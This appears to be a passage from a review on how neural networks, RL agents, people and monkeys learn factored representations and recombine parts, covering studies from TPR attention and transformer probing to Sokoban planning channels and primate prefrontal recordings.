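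A better argument for factors is that they help if the network processes them one at a time. Liu and Cao (2025), in *Independent Density Estimation for Compositional Generalization*, trained a model to pick out the object that fits a description such as "blue ball". For each word, a small network predicts every number in the object's factored code and estimates how certain each prediction is. For "blue", the prediction is confident for colour and vague for shape, and for "ball" it is the reverse. The model gives more weight to more certain predictions, so it can combine the two words even if they never appeared together in training.

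This model chose the right object every time on withheld descriptions from two reinforcement-learning environments. A comparison model that compressed the whole description into one vector was right 68.8 per cent of the time in one environment and 57.9 per cent in the other. On a third, artificial data set, Liu and Cao rotated the code so that its numbers mixed several factors. Accuracy fell as the angle approached 45 degrees and recovered towards 90 degrees, where the numbers again line up with single factors. So this model benefits from a factored code. But the researchers supplied the factors, each description concerned a single object, and the comparison model was a small one that they built themselves.

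Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, build the separation into the network's arithmetic. The method assigns a vector r to each factor, called a role, and a vector f to each value, called a filler. It represents an object as a sum of tensor products, which are tables of all the products of one vector's entries with the other's. For a target behind the agent, this is

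O = r_kind ⊗ f_target + r_position ⊗ f_behind

The role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so multiplying O by r_kind removes the position term and returns exactly f_target. The result is the same wherever the target is, so this step also works for combinations absent from training. The attention layer uses such multiplications to find objects with a given value of one factor, read another factor from them, and write the result into a new object.

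The researchers tested this on a version of the earlier task, in which one property of an object must be changed to match a second object. They withheld combinations such as red squares and supplied the factor values instead of images. Over five training runs, the new layer had a lower average error on the withheld combinations than an ordinary attention layer or a simple residual network. It kept its advantage when the code also included a component that mixed shape and colour.

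The test favours the method because the task is to replace one filler with another, which the layer does almost directly. The experiment shows that recombination is easy for a network with the right factors and operations. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz note that they compared only single layers and that the advantage may not hold when layers are stacked.

### Colour-and-shape instructions

Reinforcement-learning agents face a harder version of the problem because they learn from rewards and have to choose actions. In *Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement*, Lin, Azaman and colleagues (2023) placed an agent in a simulated room with four objects and an instruction such as "red sphere". The agent earned 10 points for reaching the right object and lost points for hitting the wrong one, hitting a wall or running out of time. It trained on 20 of the 25 possible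 pairs of five colours and five shapes. The other five pairs, which included each colour and each shape once, appeared only in tests.

Agents that trained directly on pairs took about 67,000 episodes to average 9 points on the training pairs and about 95,000 to do so on the withheld pairs. They therefore learned to recombine colours and shapes, although the instruction already encoded colour and shape separately.

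Other agents first learned single concepts from instructions that named only a colour or only a shape. An agent told "black" had to go to the black object whatever its shape. This resembles the stripes that Liang and colleagues used to teach one coordinate at a time. After this training, the agents needed about 600 episodes on pairs to reach 9 points on the training pairs and 5,500 to reach 9 points on the withheld ones. But the first stage took 168,000 episodes, so the total was higher than for direct training. If it saved about 89,000 episodes per task, the first stage would save more episodes than it used after two tasks of this kind.

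The gain was clearer on a harder test. Lin and colleagues gave the agents instructions with one colour and two shapes, such as "red sphere cylinder", without any further training. The last column gives the average reward on combinations that had no counterpart among the training pairs:

| Earlier training | Episodes | Reward, familiar combinations | Reward, unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
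| None | 0 | −29.2 | −36.5 |
| Pairs | 67,400 | 2.8 | −5.1 |
| Pairs, for longer | 168,600 | −8.3 | −23.2 |
| Single concepts | 168,000 | 1.2 | −4.0 |
| Single concepts, then pairs | 168,600 | 5.5 | 5.6 |

The agents in the last two "pairs" comparisons trained for the same total number of episodes, so their results differed because of the order and content of training. Agents that trained on pairs for longer did worse on the new instructions, perhaps because they had specialised more in two-word instructions. Learning single concepts first raised the reward on unseen combinations to the same level as on familiar ones. These agents still failed fairly often, with a reward of 5.6 out of 10, and each figure is an average over only three agents.

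The researchers also tested new values, using a version of the agent that took its word codes from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions. This agent averaged 6.9 points with five colours absent from its training, though CLIP had probably encountered the words for those colours in its own training. The shape word may also have been enough to pick the right object in some episodes.

### Pretrained codes on a robot

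The experiments above vary the training or the network. *The Role of Pretrained Representations for the OOD Generalization of RL Agents* (Träuble, Dittadi and colleagues, 2021) instead varies how disentangled the agent's code is. The researchers trained 240 autoencoders on images of a robot finger and a cube, froze them, and trained 11,520 policies on their codes to either reach the cube or push it to a goal.

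The autoencoders trained on cubes of eight colours, but each policy trained on only four. The researchers tested the policies on the other four colours, on colours new to the autoencoders as well, on a sphere instead of a cube, and on a real robot. These tests use new values rather than new combinations of known ones. They check whether a policy can ignore a factor that doesn't matter to the task, which should be easy if the code keeps colour separate.

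Disentanglement was weakly correlated with success on the reaching task when the colours were new only to the policy, and uncorrelated when they were also new to the autoencoder. The weak correlation disappeared when Träuble and colleagues compared codes that let a small network predict the true factors equally accurately. Disentangled codes had done better because they were more informative, and separating the factors brought no further benefit.

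This weakens the evidence from DARLA, because Higgins and colleagues reported a correlation between disentanglement and transfer without this control for information. One possible objection is that nothing makes an ordinary policy network read the variables separately. Träuble and colleagues penalised the weights in the policy's first layer to encourage it to rely on fewer variables. The penalty improved generalisation, but more disentangled codes still had no clear advantage.

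Many policies still generalised well. When a sphere in familiar colours replaced the cube, every policy brought the finger within 5 centimetres of it on average. On the real robot, about 80 per cent of 50 selected policies did so with green and blue cubes, without further training. The best predictor of this success, ahead of every disentanglement score, was a small test of the code. The researchers trained a simple network to read the factors from the code for images with some colours, then measured its errors on images with other colours. The test needs only a few labelled images.

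## Measurements of networks that were not told to factor

ACF, CMID and separate networks for each factor all add something to ordinary training to keep factors apart, which may be unnecessary if ordinary training already does this. Representing the parts might be the easiest way for a network to predict a world made of parts, and with enough data and capacity the network might also learn to recombine them. Researchers can check this by training plain networks on data whose hidden factors they know, then examining the networks' activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next.

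### Five hidden processes in one sequence

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers to predict the next token in sequences generated by five hidden processes. At each step, every process emits one symbol. Three of the processes have three possible symbols and the other two have four, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations. They gave each combination an arbitrary number as its token, and the network received only these numbers, which do not themselves reveal that each one stands for five symbols.

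To predict well, the network has to estimate the hidden state of each process from the tokens so far. For a process with three hidden states, the estimate consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so two numbers describe it. The two processes with four symbols have no finite list of hidden states, but their estimates also take two numbers. A factored code for the five processes therefore needs 5 × 2 = 10 numbers. A joint code tracks the probabilities of all 3⁵ = 243 combinations, which takes 242 numbers.

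If the processes run independently, both codes contain the same information, because multiplying the separate estimates gives the joint one. Predictive accuracy therefore doesn't favour either code, just as Gomez and colleagues' objective doesn't favour the right factors over scrambled ones.

Shai and colleagues first used linear probes to check that the network tracked all five processes. A linear probe is a model, fitted after the network is trained, to predict a known variable from a weighted sum of the network's activations. The probes recovered all five estimates accurately.

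A successful probe doesn't show that the network represents the variable separately. Suppose a network has 12 units, one for each combination of 3 kinds of object, including walls, and 4 positions around the agent, and exactly one unit is active at a time. This is a single partition, yet a probe can detect walls perfectly by adding up the four wall units. If the probe's training data contained no walls behind the agent, it would learn nothing about the unit for that combination and would miss those walls.

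The researchers therefore counted how many directions were needed to account for 95 per cent of the variation in the activations. By this measure, an ideal factored code needs 10 directions and an ideal joint code needs 135. The network used about 100 before training and 11 afterwards. A network with layers 480 numbers wide gave similar results, which suggests that the low count did not arise only because the original layers, at 120 numbers wide, were too narrow for the full joint code.

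To test whether each process had its own directions, Shai and colleagues varied the symbols of one process at a time, keeping the other four fixed, and counted the directions again. If the processes share no directions, the five counts should add up to the count for the combined data. After training, they added up to 14, and the combined count was 12, so the separation was close but not exact. The separation was already present in the table that converts tokens into vectors. The network had learned from the sequences alone which tokens have a symbol in common.

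In another experiment, the processes formed a chain, in which the symbols of earlier processes determined the rules for later ones. The network again ended up with about 10 directions. The five estimates can still be updated one by one, because the token determines which rule applied to each process. A factored MDP likewise allows a factor to have other factors as parents.

### When the processes do not factor

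Shai and colleagues then replaced a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones. The network can't tell which tokens were replaced, so keeping five separate estimates loses information.

In a smaller example, an agent considers four situations equally likely, and a faulty sensor reports a wall on the left. Half the time the sensor reports the truth, and the rest of the time it picks one of the four reports at random.

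| Situation | Correct probability | Probability from separate estimates of kind and position |
|---|---|---|
| Wall on the left | 0.625 | 0.5625 |
| Wall on the right | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Target on the left | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| Target on the right | 0.125 | 0.0625 |

Both columns give a 75 per cent chance of a wall and a 75 per cent chance that the object is on the left. Only the correct column contains the link between them. If the report is wrong about the object's kind, it must be noise, so it gives no information about position. If the agent now touches the object and finds that it is a target, the chance that it is on the left should fall to 50 per cent, but an agent with two separate estimates still puts it at 75 per cent. Keeping the estimates separate loses about 0.07 bits, the kind of loss that Schwarcz studies as Factorization Regret.

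At every noise level, up to ε = 0.5, the network's code shrank to about 10 directions within a few hundred training steps, although a joint code would have predicted better. With ε at 0.05 or below, the code stayed almost as compact as it was without noise. At higher levels, it gradually spread into more directions and the predictions improved. Even at ε = 0.5, the final code was closer to a factored code than to a joint one.

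Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias of transformers towards factoring. Training may also first pick up whatever improves predictions most, and separate estimates may already capture most of what is predictable. Under either explanation, a network can look more factored early in training than later. Plain recurrent networks, an older design, factored less sharply. They needed about 10 directions with layers 32 numbers wide and about 16 with layers 64 wide.

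### How much of this applies to reinforcement learning

These networks never chose an action or received a reward. They had to predict every token, so they benefited from tracking all five processes. An agent that learns from rewards benefits only from tracking what affects its return, so it may merge a wall on the left with a wall on the right, like the robot with five concepts.

The network also had no effect on the hidden processes, whereas an agent's behaviour affects which factor values it encounters together. Some factors, such as the ball and the opponent's paddle in Pong, are hard to tell apart for other reasons.

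The experiments also did not withhold any combination of symbols. The transformer learned each token's vector from sequences that contained the token, so its neat table would not have helped with a new token. Arnal and colleagues point out this limit of learned codes.

The findings apply best to an agent's world model, which also learns by predicting what comes next. They give reason to expect that a world model will represent independent parts of the environment separately if its data cover them well. They are weak evidence about policies, which need not factor even when the world does. Shai and colleagues think it plausible that larger models also factor, because these have far more to represent, but their own networks were small and trained on synthetic sequences.

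### Learning many tasks

Gomez and colleagues expected the variety of an agent's tasks to separate the factors. Johnston and Fusi (2023) report evidence for this in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. In their experiments, learning many tasks led ordinary feedforward networks to represent the underlying variables in a separable form, whether they learned from correct answers or by reinforcement. These representations let the networks learn new tasks from a few examples.

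*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves a related result. A network receives a series of noisy observations of a point whose coordinates are the hidden factors. Each task is to estimate the probability that the point lies on one side of a particular line. If there are at least as many tasks as factors, and the lines run in sufficiently different directions, a network that does the tasks optimally must contain the best estimate of every factor in its internal state.

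The proof depends on the noise. A point close to the line gets a probability near one half, and the probability moves towards 0 or 1 as the point moves away, so each answer determines the point's distance from the line. The distances from two crossing lines are enough to locate a point on a plane. Without noise, every answer would be exactly 0 or 1 and would not determine the distance.

In the rotation example, a network could learn only whether z₁ + z₂ is positive and whether z₁ − z₂ is positive. The signed distances from the two task boundaries are the rotated variables u and v, and z₁ is their sum divided by √2. A linear probe can therefore recover z₁ and z₂ from this network, but it can recover u and v just as easily. Vafidis and colleagues call a code disentangled if the directions for different factors are at right angles. When the factors have the same scale, the rotated pair also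 meets this definition. The theorem guarantees that the factors are readable, but it doesn't distinguish them from their rotations.

The experiments used recurrent networks and transformers trained on correct answers. Once there were at least as many tasks as factors, readouts of the factors also worked on cases outside the data used to fit them. The theory applies however the network learned its tasks, provided it is good at them and outputs graded probabilities. A policy that always takes the best action doesn't meet the second condition, because it shows which side of a decision boundary a state is on but not how far away it is. Estimates of action values would be closer to what the theorem requires.

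### More data and larger networks

In the vision experiments on withheld combinations, ordinary classifiers did well when training covered most combinations and badly when it covered few. One response is to use more data and larger networks.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, tested this on tasks built from modules. Each module is a set of network weights, and a task blends a few modules into a small network whose outputs the learner must reproduce. With 32 modules and up to six per task, over a million combinations are possible. The learner is an ordinary multilayer network with no modules of its own, and it receives an input and a description of the task.

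Redhardt and colleagues withheld between an eighth and 99 per cent of the tasks, trained on the rest and tested on the withheld ones. Performance on withheld tasks improved as they increased the number of tasks or, given enough data, the size of the learner. Size helped even though a larger network has more room to memorise its training tasks. The number of training tasks needed for nearly perfect results grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. They prove that a network can reproduce every blend with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but they don't prove that training will find this solution.

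The form of the task description made little difference in a test with 16 modules and up to three per task. The learner scored between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is perfect) on withheld tasks, even when the description was a scrambled code or a set of worked examples. Linear probes could recover the task's modules from the activations of successful learners. In learners that failed, the deeper layers had lost this information, even if the description listed the modules directly. The drawing network of Liang and colleagues also mixed together coordinates that it had received separately.

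Redhardt and colleagues repeated the experiments in a grid world where rewards combined several preferences. The network had to output the best action for a given combination of preferences. On withheld combinations it chose correctly about 92 per cent of the time when the description was simple and 82 to 84 per cent when it was scrambled. This is the part of the study closest to reinforcement learning, but the network learned from the best actions, not from trial and error. It also recombined parts of the reward, whereas an agent that meets a target behind it for the first time must recombine parts of the state.

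### Which combinations training has to cover

Scale didn't help if the training tasks covered the modules badly. Performance dropped when a module never appeared in training, when a few modules appeared very rarely, and when every module appeared but they fell into two groups that never occurred together. It did not drop when a few modules appeared more often than the others.

To see why separate groups cause trouble, suppose the value of an action is the sum of a term for the kind of object and a term for its position. Training covers walls on the left and right, and targets ahead and behind. Raising the wall term by 5 and lowering the left and right terms by 5 changes no prediction on the training data, but it raises the prediction for a wall ahead by 5, so the data don't determine that prediction. If training also includes walls ahead, the five combinations determine the other three. For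 ten kinds and ten positions, 19 well-chosen combinations out of 100 are enough.

Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, found the same pattern in image networks. They separately varied the amount of data, the number of concepts and the share of combinations in training. Generalisation depended on the diversity of the data, and more data alone was not enough. When training covered more of the combinations, the networks came to represent an image as a sum of one component per concept. The researchers prove that a network with this structure can generalise perfectly from few combinations. They suggest that two large pretrained image networks, DINO and CLIP, only partly have this structure, because both did better than chance on such tests but far from perfectly.

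This economy disappears if the factors interact. According to Arnal and colleagues, a network with suitable input codes can predict the output for a new input only if the values of each set of parents have already occurred together. When a robot has to match a key to a door by colour, the right action has both colours as parents, so experience with each colour separately does not cover a new pair. They also found that ordinary networks learned distributions with hidden factors more efficiently than unstructured distributions, which agrees with the results of Redhardt and colleagues.

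*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) measures the effect of vocabulary size on a robot that explores to learn instructions made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. The largest vocabulary had 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, or 180 instructions, and the smallest had 4, 4 and 3, or 48. The robot always learned from a third of the instructions. It performed equally well on these with every vocabulary, but its success on the other two thirds fell from 85.1 per cent with the largest vocabulary to 29 per cent with the smallest. The robot had 60 instructions to learn from with the largest vocabulary and only 16 with the smallest, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of a richer vocabulary from that of more examples.

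### Probes inside a Sokoban agent

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines an agent that learned the puzzle game Sokoban from rewards, without an explicit model of how the game works. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back. The board has 8 × 8 squares, and each of the network's three main layers stores 32 numbers for every square.

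The researchers guessed that the agent might plan with two variables per square: the direction in which it will next push a box off the square, and the direction from which it will next step onto the square. Each variable can also take the value "never". The box variable alone gives 64 labels with five possible values each, so a single list of all box plans would need up to 5⁶⁴ (about 5 × 10⁴⁴) entries, though walls and the rules of the game exclude most of them.

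Linear probes predicted both variables from the 32 numbers for a single square. A probe can also succeed by working out the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the raw board, and these did far worse. The plans the probes revealed became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before its first move.

A network may contain a variable that a probe can read but the network never uses. For example, the activations may encode the colour of a background lamp because it is in the image, even if no action depends on it. To test for use, researchers change the variable inside the network and check whether the behaviour changes accordingly. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. They then added the probes' directions to the activations to mark the short route as "never"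 and the start of the long one as planned.

The agent took the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of levels, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent when the researchers added random directions. For boxes, the figures were 56 to 81 per cent and 4 to 32 per cent. The agent therefore uses these variables. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a version of Pac-Man and in a different network that plays Sokoban, but leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

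*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examines a network of the same design in more detail. The network has 3 × 32 = 96 channels, each holding one number for every square. Twenty channels track the future movement of boxes and ten that of the agent, each for a single direction. Another 29 combine two or more directions, and the researchers could not interpret 21. Erasing the stored values of all 59 movement channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by only 10.5 per cent, while erasing 37 movement channels chosen at random lowered it by 41.3 per cent. Training thus produced a usable code that separates some directions and mixes others.

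Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to make the agent take a different action. Changing the activations along the direction of a probe for box movement worked 82.5 per cent of the time, but using a probe for the agent's own movement worked only 20.7 per cent of the time. Changing the agent-movement channels directly worked 53.2 per cent of the time. The researchers say this is lower than for boxes because these channels affect the choice only when the agent is not pushing a box. A variable may therefore affect a network's choices in some states but not in others.

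The networks in both studies have part of the factoring built in. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every square and stores the results in the same layout as the board, so it starts with a separate place for each position. Training only had to determine what to store there. An agent that learns about "left" and "behind" from a moving camera has no such grid. The shared weights also helped the Sokoban agent solve larger boards than the 10 × 10 ones it trained on. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend a plan from one square to the next by 1.4, the agent solved a 40 × 40 level.

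## Behavioural and neural studies of people and animals

People and animals, like artificial agents, can learn about the parts of a situation or about whole combinations of them. For example, a pianist who takes up the guitar can still play the songs she knows, although every finger movement is new. Experimenters test which kind of learning has occurred by changing one part, keeping the rest, and checking what carries over.

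### Transferring goals and movements separately or together

*Compositional clustering in task structure learning* (Franklin and Frank, 2018) models a learner that searches for a hidden goal in a 6 × 6 grid and must learn which of its eight actions moves it in which direction. Each context has its own goal and its own mapping from actions to movements, but several contexts may share a goal, a mapping or both.

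A joint (or conjunctive) learner gives each context one label for the goal and mapping together, which produces a single partition of contexts. An independent (or compositional) learner has a factored description, with one label for the context's goal and another for its mapping.

The independent and joint learners both prefer labels that have been common. After N contexts, each learner gives probability N_k/(N + α) to a label that appeared in N_k of them, and α/(N + α) to a new label. Suppose two contexts had mapping 1 and goal A, and a third had mapping 2 and goal B. With α = 1, the independent learner expects goal A in a fourth context with probability 2/4 and goal B with probability 1/4. If the first moves there reveal mapping 2, the independent learner still favours A, whereas the joint learner favours B, the only goal it has met with that mapping.

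The mapping usually becomes clear first. In the simulations, the first action in a new context gave 2 bits of information about the mapping and only 0.07 bits about the goal. The two learners therefore differ mainly in how they guess the goal. The table gives the average number of steps they needed in two kinds of world, with fewer steps being better:

| World | Independent | Joint | No transfer | Mixture of both |
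|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four contexts, each with a different pairing of two goals and two mappings | 205 | 267 | 264 | 235 |
| Eight contexts, each of four goals always with its own mapping | 442 | 384 | 526 | 418 |

In the first world, the joint learner did no better than one that started afresh each time, because no goal appeared with the same mapping in more than one context. In the second world, the mapping revealed the goal, but the independent learner did not use this information.

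With unlimited experience, the joint learner does at least as well as independent clustering, because it can learn that goals and mappings are unrelated. With little experience, a weak link between them is hard to tell from chance. In a simplified simulation, independent clustering predicted goals better even when mappings carried up to about 0.2 bits of information about them. Errors in recognising the mapping also favoured independent clustering. Ignoring a real link still loses information, and Factorization Regret measures a related loss in artificial agents.

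Franklin and Frank also simulated a row of six rooms with three doors each, where a wrong door sent the learner back to the first room. The same door was right in every room, but the mapping changed. A learner without transfer needed about 4.5 times as many steps as the independent learner and 1.9 times as many as the joint one.

The mixture in the last column of the table keeps both sets of labels and relies more on whichever has predicted rewards better. It always performed better than the worse learner but never as well as the better one.

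### What people transfer

In *Generalizing to generalize* (Franklin and Frank, 2020), participants used unfamiliar keys to steer a circle through a grid to one of several labelled squares, only one of which gave a reward. Colours marked the contexts. After training, participants were given new contexts without being told that anything from the old ones might apply.

The first experiment tied each goal to one mapping. In the new contexts, some of the 129 participants saw the same pairings again and others saw them switched. Like a joint learner, people chose the correct goal more often when the pairings stayed the same, and how common that goal had been made no difference.

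The second experiment loosened the tie. The seven training contexts combined goals and mappings as follows:

| | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Goal D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping 1 | 2 contexts | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mapping 2 | 1 context | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Given mapping 2, a joint learner has no reason to prefer A to B, but an independent learner prefers A because it is the most common goal overall. The 114 participants did better in new contexts that paired mapping 2 with A than in those that paired it with B, as an independent learner would. Given mapping 1, a joint learner should find D more easily than C, which it has never encountered with that mapping, but participants showed no such difference. On the first trial of a new context they chose A about 31 per cent of the time, a modest preference compared with the 25 per cent expected by chance.

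People in this experiment transferred goals to new contexts even though doing so didn't increase their reward. Simulated learners that started afresh in each context earned more reward than any that generalised, because the researchers had chosen the new contexts to distinguish between the models.

In the third experiment, the link between goals and mappings was intermediate in strength, and the 115 participants showed signs of both kinds of transfer. Franklin and Frank measured the link as the share of uncertainty about the goal that knowing the mapping removes. This share was 100 per cent in the first experiment, about 30 per cent in the third and about 16 per cent in the second. As the link weakened, people's behaviour moved from joint towards independent transfer, as the mixture model predicts.

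Memory load could also explain that order. The first experiment had three training contexts, the third had five and the second had seven, so people had more to remember as the link weakened. Franklin and Frank acknowledge that people may fall back on separate parts when there are too many pairs to remember. An experiment that varied the link while keeping the number of contexts and goals fixed would separate the two explanations.

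### Learning about features or whole objects

A child who has tasted green crispy apples and yellow mushy bananas can judge a green mushy avocado by its colour and texture, or treat it as a new object she knows nothing about. Judging by features also gives her fewer values to learn, just as separate classifiers need fewer classes than a single list.

Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision*, argue that faster learning matters more than this saving. Suppose there are red and blue squares and triangles, chosen equally often. Each object then receives feedback on a quarter of the trials, but each colour and each shape on half. If each outcome moves an estimate 10 per cent of the way towards that outcome, then 12 trials after the rewards change, an object's value still carries 73 per cent of the old estimate and a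 colour's value only 53 per cent. A learner who tracks objects could match the speed of learning about colours by moving 19 per cent of the way each time, but this would roughly double the variance of the estimates.

Features mislead if an object's value is not predictable from its parts. Farashahi and colleagues therefore varied how well colours and shapes (or similar features) predicted the rewards. In each of four experiments, participants chose between two objects on every trial and learned from the rewards they received. The last column shows how many people's choices fitted a feature-based model better than an object-based one:

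| Objects | Feature values | Rewards | Do features predict objects' values? | Feature-based learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | change every 48 trials | well | 38 of 43 |
| 4 | 4 | change every 48 trials | badly | 5 of 21 |
| 9 | 6 | fixed | partly | 8 of 27 |
| 16 | 8 | fixed | somewhat better | 19 of 25 |

The first row is the most informative about factoring. There were as many feature values as objects, so a factored description was no shorter, yet most people used it. Its advantage must have been that people could learn about two things from each reward. The second row is weaker evidence, because the researchers excluded almost half of the participants, nearly all of them for performing no better than chance.

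When rewards were fixed, people had time to learn slowly, and in the nine-object experiment they began with features and moved to objects. Farashahi and colleagues asked them at intervals to estimate each object's chance of reward. Knowledge of whole objects accounted for about a third of the weight in the early estimates and almost two thirds in the late ones. With 16 objects, the weight on whole objects rose only from 0.17 to 0.24. That experiment had both more objects and more predictive features, so it doesn't show which of the two kept people from switching. Farashahi, Xu and colleagues also found the move from features to objects with naturalistic stimuli, in *Learning arbitrary stimulus-reward associations for naturalistic stimuli*.

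This suggests that an artificial agent should keep both kinds of description, using factors for its first guesses and whole combinations to correct them later. The simulated neural network that best matched people's behaviour stored values for both features and objects, and on each trial it used whichever gave the clearer preference.

Therapy Toronto's *Study suggests how we make decisions depends on how uncertain we are* reports a finding by Alireza Soltani, the senior author of the 2017 study, about both people and monkeys. When they know the probability and size of a reward, they multiply the two, but when they have to learn the probability, they compare the two attributes additively. This shows that monkeys also handle attributes separately under uncertainty, but not that they later move on to evaluating whole objects.

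### Monkeys that learn a combination from scratch

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) come closer to that second question in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*. They recorded brain activity while two macaques learned a new rule. The monkeys saw a blue or green stimulus, then a square or a diamond. They received juice after blue with a square or green with a diamond, but not after the other two pairs. As with the key and the door, neither colour nor shape alone predicted the reward.

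The monkeys only had to keep their eyes still, but as they learned, they increasingly looked away on trials that would bring no reward. Early in training, a linear classifier could read the colour, the shape and the rewarded combination from activity in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and control. Later, the signals for colour and shape had weakened, but the signal for the combination had not. The electrodes moved between sessions, so the early and late recordings came from different samples of neurons, 376 in all.

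This resembles what Gomez and colleagues' objective would produce from a single task. If only the combination of colour and shape matters, one yes-or-no label is enough, and separate factors for each are unnecessary. The label was also reusable, since the activity for old and new pairs came to line up along a shared direction when the monkeys met the same rule with new stimuli.

### Shared activity across tasks

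Several tasks with overlapping parts should favour a different code, and Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, tested this in two macaques. On every trial, the monkey saw a shape that was more or less red or green and more or less like one of two outlines. It answered by looking towards one of four corners of the screen. The three tasks shared their parts:

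| | Answer upper left or lower right | Answer upper right or lower left |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the colour | Task C1 | Task C2 |
| Judge the shape | Task S1 | Not used |

The activity of many neurons at one moment is a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A subspace is a small set of directions in that space, such as the direction that separates activity for red from activity for green. Tafazoli and colleagues tested whether two tasks use the same subspace by training a classifier on one task and applying it to another. In the prefrontal cortex, a classifier trained to tell red from green in C2 also did so in C1, from 65 milliseconds after the stimulus appeared. It could not have relied on the eye movement, because red required a movement to a different corner in each task. A classifier for the answer also transferred between S1 and C1.

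A brain with separate codes for "red in C1" and "red in C2" would fail this test, although a probe could still read the colour within each task. Some regions came close to having such separate codes. In three other cortical areas, the colour code carried over between tasks more weakly and later. In the striatum, a deeper structure, it did not carry over significantly, although neurons there also carried colour information.

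The monkeys had to work out the current task from rewards. After the task changed from judging shape to judging colour, a classifier's accuracy at reading colour from the shared subspace rose from 64 to 69 per cent between trials 40 and 110. Accuracy for shape fell from 53 to 49 per cent, which is chance. The shifts are small, but they tracked the monkeys' growing belief that colour now mattered, which the researchers read from neural activity before each stimulus. Tafazoli and colleagues suggest that strengthening the relevant signal and suppressing the others reduces the interference caused by sharing the subspace.

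The experiment doesn't test whether sharing parts speeds up the learning of new tasks, and Tafazoli and colleagues leave that question open. The monkeys had practised all three tasks for months, so C1 was not a new combination for them. The unused cell of the table could test this. If the parts are reusable, a monkey that knows the other three tasks should learn to judge shape and answer on the second axis faster than one that has practised tasks without those parts. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* (2025) reports that greater overlap between memory subspaces in one part of the prefrontal cortex was correlated with better performance. This suggests that sharing may help, but a correlation can't establish the cause.

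### Where the parts come from

In these experiments, the researchers chose the parts and presented them in a form the participants could already perceive. Franklin and Frank's goals were marked with letters, and Farashahi and colleagues' participants had been able to tell colours from shapes since childhood. Participants only had to work out whether to connect the parts or keep them separate. An agent that starts with camera images and an untrained network has to find the parts first. A record of what an adult brain represents doesn't show how the brain learned to represent it.

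A few studies come closer to the problem of finding the parts. *Decomposing dynamical subprocesses for compositional generalization* (2024) reports that people who watched sequences generated by several simultaneous processes separated the processes and recombined them in similar tasks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* (2025) found that people who had to discover a hidden coordinate system generalised to new combinations better when related trials came in blocks.

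*Neural representation of action symbols in primate frontal cortex* (Tian, Garzón Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest case of animals building actions from their own learned parts. Two macaques learned to trace simple shapes on a touchscreen for juice. The reward depended mainly on accuracy, and each monkey settled on its own stroke for each shape. When the monkeys then copied complicated figures they had never seen, more than 74 per cent of their strokes matched one from their own repertoire, and fewer than 21 per cent matched one from the other monkey's. They also used familiar strokes for figures halfway between two practised shapes, drawing the same figure sometimes with one stroke and sometimes with the other.

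Of eight areas of the frontal cortex, only the ventral premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, represented each stroke with a signal that stayed similar across sizes and places on the screen, fell into a distinct category and recurred when the stroke was part of a longer drawing.

The two monkeys could reuse their learned strokes in new combinations. But they developed different strokes after practising the same shapes, so the task alone did not determine the parts. The training also made the problem easier than the one an artificial agent faces, because the researchers roughly set the size of each part by starting with shapes that a single stroke could draw.
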